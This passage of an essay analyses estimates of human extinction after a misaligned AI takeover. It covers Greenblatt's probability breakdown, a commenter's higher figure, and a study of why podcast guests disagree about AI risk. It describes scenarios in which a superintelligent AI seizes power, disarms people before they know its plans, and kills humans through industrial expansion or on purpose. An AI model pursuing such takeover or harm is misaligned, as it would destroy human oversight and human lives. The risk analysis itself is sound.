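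Rendall and colleagues also think that humans and an AI could each have a reason to strike first, much as Salib and Goldstein do. They conclude that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction, but that none of their scenarios is inevitable. Citing Bales's 2025 paper on takeover and disempowerment, they say it is uncertain whether an AI's goals would conflict with human ones in this way. They think the possible loss is large enough to justify precautions even if the fears are probably unfounded.

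This is a reasonable case for avoiding a race, but it includes no estimate of how much an AI would gain from the resources humans need. The ants would have been safer if the engineers could have moved the dam at almost no cost. Ecology might be a starting point for measuring the overlap between what an AI would use and what humans need. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

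### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research come closest to directly answering whether an AI would kill all humans after taking over, because they start from a successful takeover. He counts it as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He thinks an AI with all the power and no motivation to keep humans alive would end up killing all of them, probably through industrial expansion.

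He therefore estimates how likely the AI is to have such a motivation and whether it would be enough:

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or because someone else would reward it.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient. The chance that humans have this protection is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.
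3. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a large motivation, which he sets at more than one part in a thousand. This reduces the 20% to about 15% and raises the chance of protection to about 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all, which makes people slightly safer still.

He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Even a small motivation to spare humans can be enough, because sparing them would take few resources.

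He then adds two other causes, an active wish to kill or alter people and the takeover itself.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not estimated, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion has not killed everyone. Adding the chances of extinction gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. Treating the three causes as independent would give between 22% and 23%, so the method of combining them hardly matters. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore:

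0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

His estimate that about half of all people would die is an average over very different outcomes, so it does not mean he expects about half of humanity to survive.

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the first step, the chance that the AI has any motivation to keep people alive. He gives a 15% chance that it has none, which matches his estimate for extinction through industrial expansion, though he doesn't derive one from the other. One reader of his notes agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10–15%. If every AI without such concern eventually killed everyone, this change alone would raise the chance of extinction from 15% to at least 85%. Nobody can measure the chance of such concern, so the estimate is best treated as Greenblatt's judgement.

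### A much higher estimate

Another commenter expects about 89% of people to die if misaligned AI takes over. He thinks AI would probably kill either almost everyone or almost no one. Without assuming a takeover, he gives superintelligence a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of causing extinction or leaving only a tiny number alive under total control.

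He doesn't show how he gets from these numbers to 89%, but we can reproduce it. Suppose that takeovers happen only in the 37% of cases where more than 1% of people die, and that the middle group loses half its people on average:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If this is how he reached it, he assumes that every AI takeover kills many people. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself might kill almost no one. Including some such takeovers would lower the 89%. The two also use different categories, since Greenblatt would count people in a zoo as survivors.

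The commenter first argues that humans would fight back. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. Greenblatt's cases in which industry kills billions but others survive would then be rare. The argument seems right for an AI that people could still hurt. A vastly stronger AI could disarm people before they knew what it was planning, and they would then pose little threat to it.

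He also argues that defences tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until too many patients arrive, and armies protect civilians until they are beaten. He adds that among airliner accidents that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. The point about defences helps explain how deaths could rise suddenly. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because passengers share the same crash, while humans live in very different places. RAND's analysis of nuclear war describes a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves survivors.

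His remaining reason is that AI may be irrational. He says models that defy people today are often acting out a deluded or malicious character, and a superintelligence might similarly kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. This gets some support from the experiments in which one added sentence changed a model's behaviour. But an erratic AI might also abandon a long and difficult plan, and RAND's team thinks extinction would require further action after society collapsed.

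Both estimates are personal judgements, not results from a tested model. Greenblatt doesn't think the difference between them should change what people do, since humans would lose control of their future either way. That is a fair point about policy, but the estimates still imply very different chances of human survival.

### What people disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where such disagreements begin by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and early 2026. The study used language models to split each guest's argument into premises and sort them by type. On existential risk, it compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, for a total of 9,182 pairs after excluding those from the same speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other.

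For each pair, they looked for the premises underlying the disagreement. The table compares these with the premises the speakers used overall. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

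The two sides mostly agree that extinction would be terrible, but disagree about what AI will become and what would follow. In one pair, Yann LeCun thinks powerful AI will arrive gradually and good AI systems can contain bad ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, answers that there would be no second chance after an existential disaster.

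The main arguments in Koçak and colleagues' paper fit fairly well under motive, capability and control, although the paper doesn't sort them this way. The leading pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers make, is about motive. It holds that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. Another common one, about control, is that technology is outpacing human oversight. The leading optimistic argument, which 10 speakers make, is about capability. It holds that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The optimists' argument about motive, that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, appears in only six chains of reasoning.

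The most common arguments on the two sides therefore address different questions. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence is a long way off and that it would kill everyone if it arrived. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models can make mistakes when extracting arguments. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

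Expert surveys have a similar problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure is not an estimate of extinction risk, because an AI could seek power and fail, or gain power without killing everyone. The survey is also three years old, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until human-level AI have fallen quickly in recent years.

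Forecasts of extinction combine all these steps in one number. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Suppose two people both say 5%. If one thinks a takeover has a 20% chance, that implies a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, as in Greenblatt's estimate. If the other gives a takeover only a 6% chance, the implied chance of extinction after one is about 83%. Despite their identical forecasts, they differ widely on whether a misaligned AI in control would let humans live. A survey would have to ask about takeover and extinction separately to reveal this.
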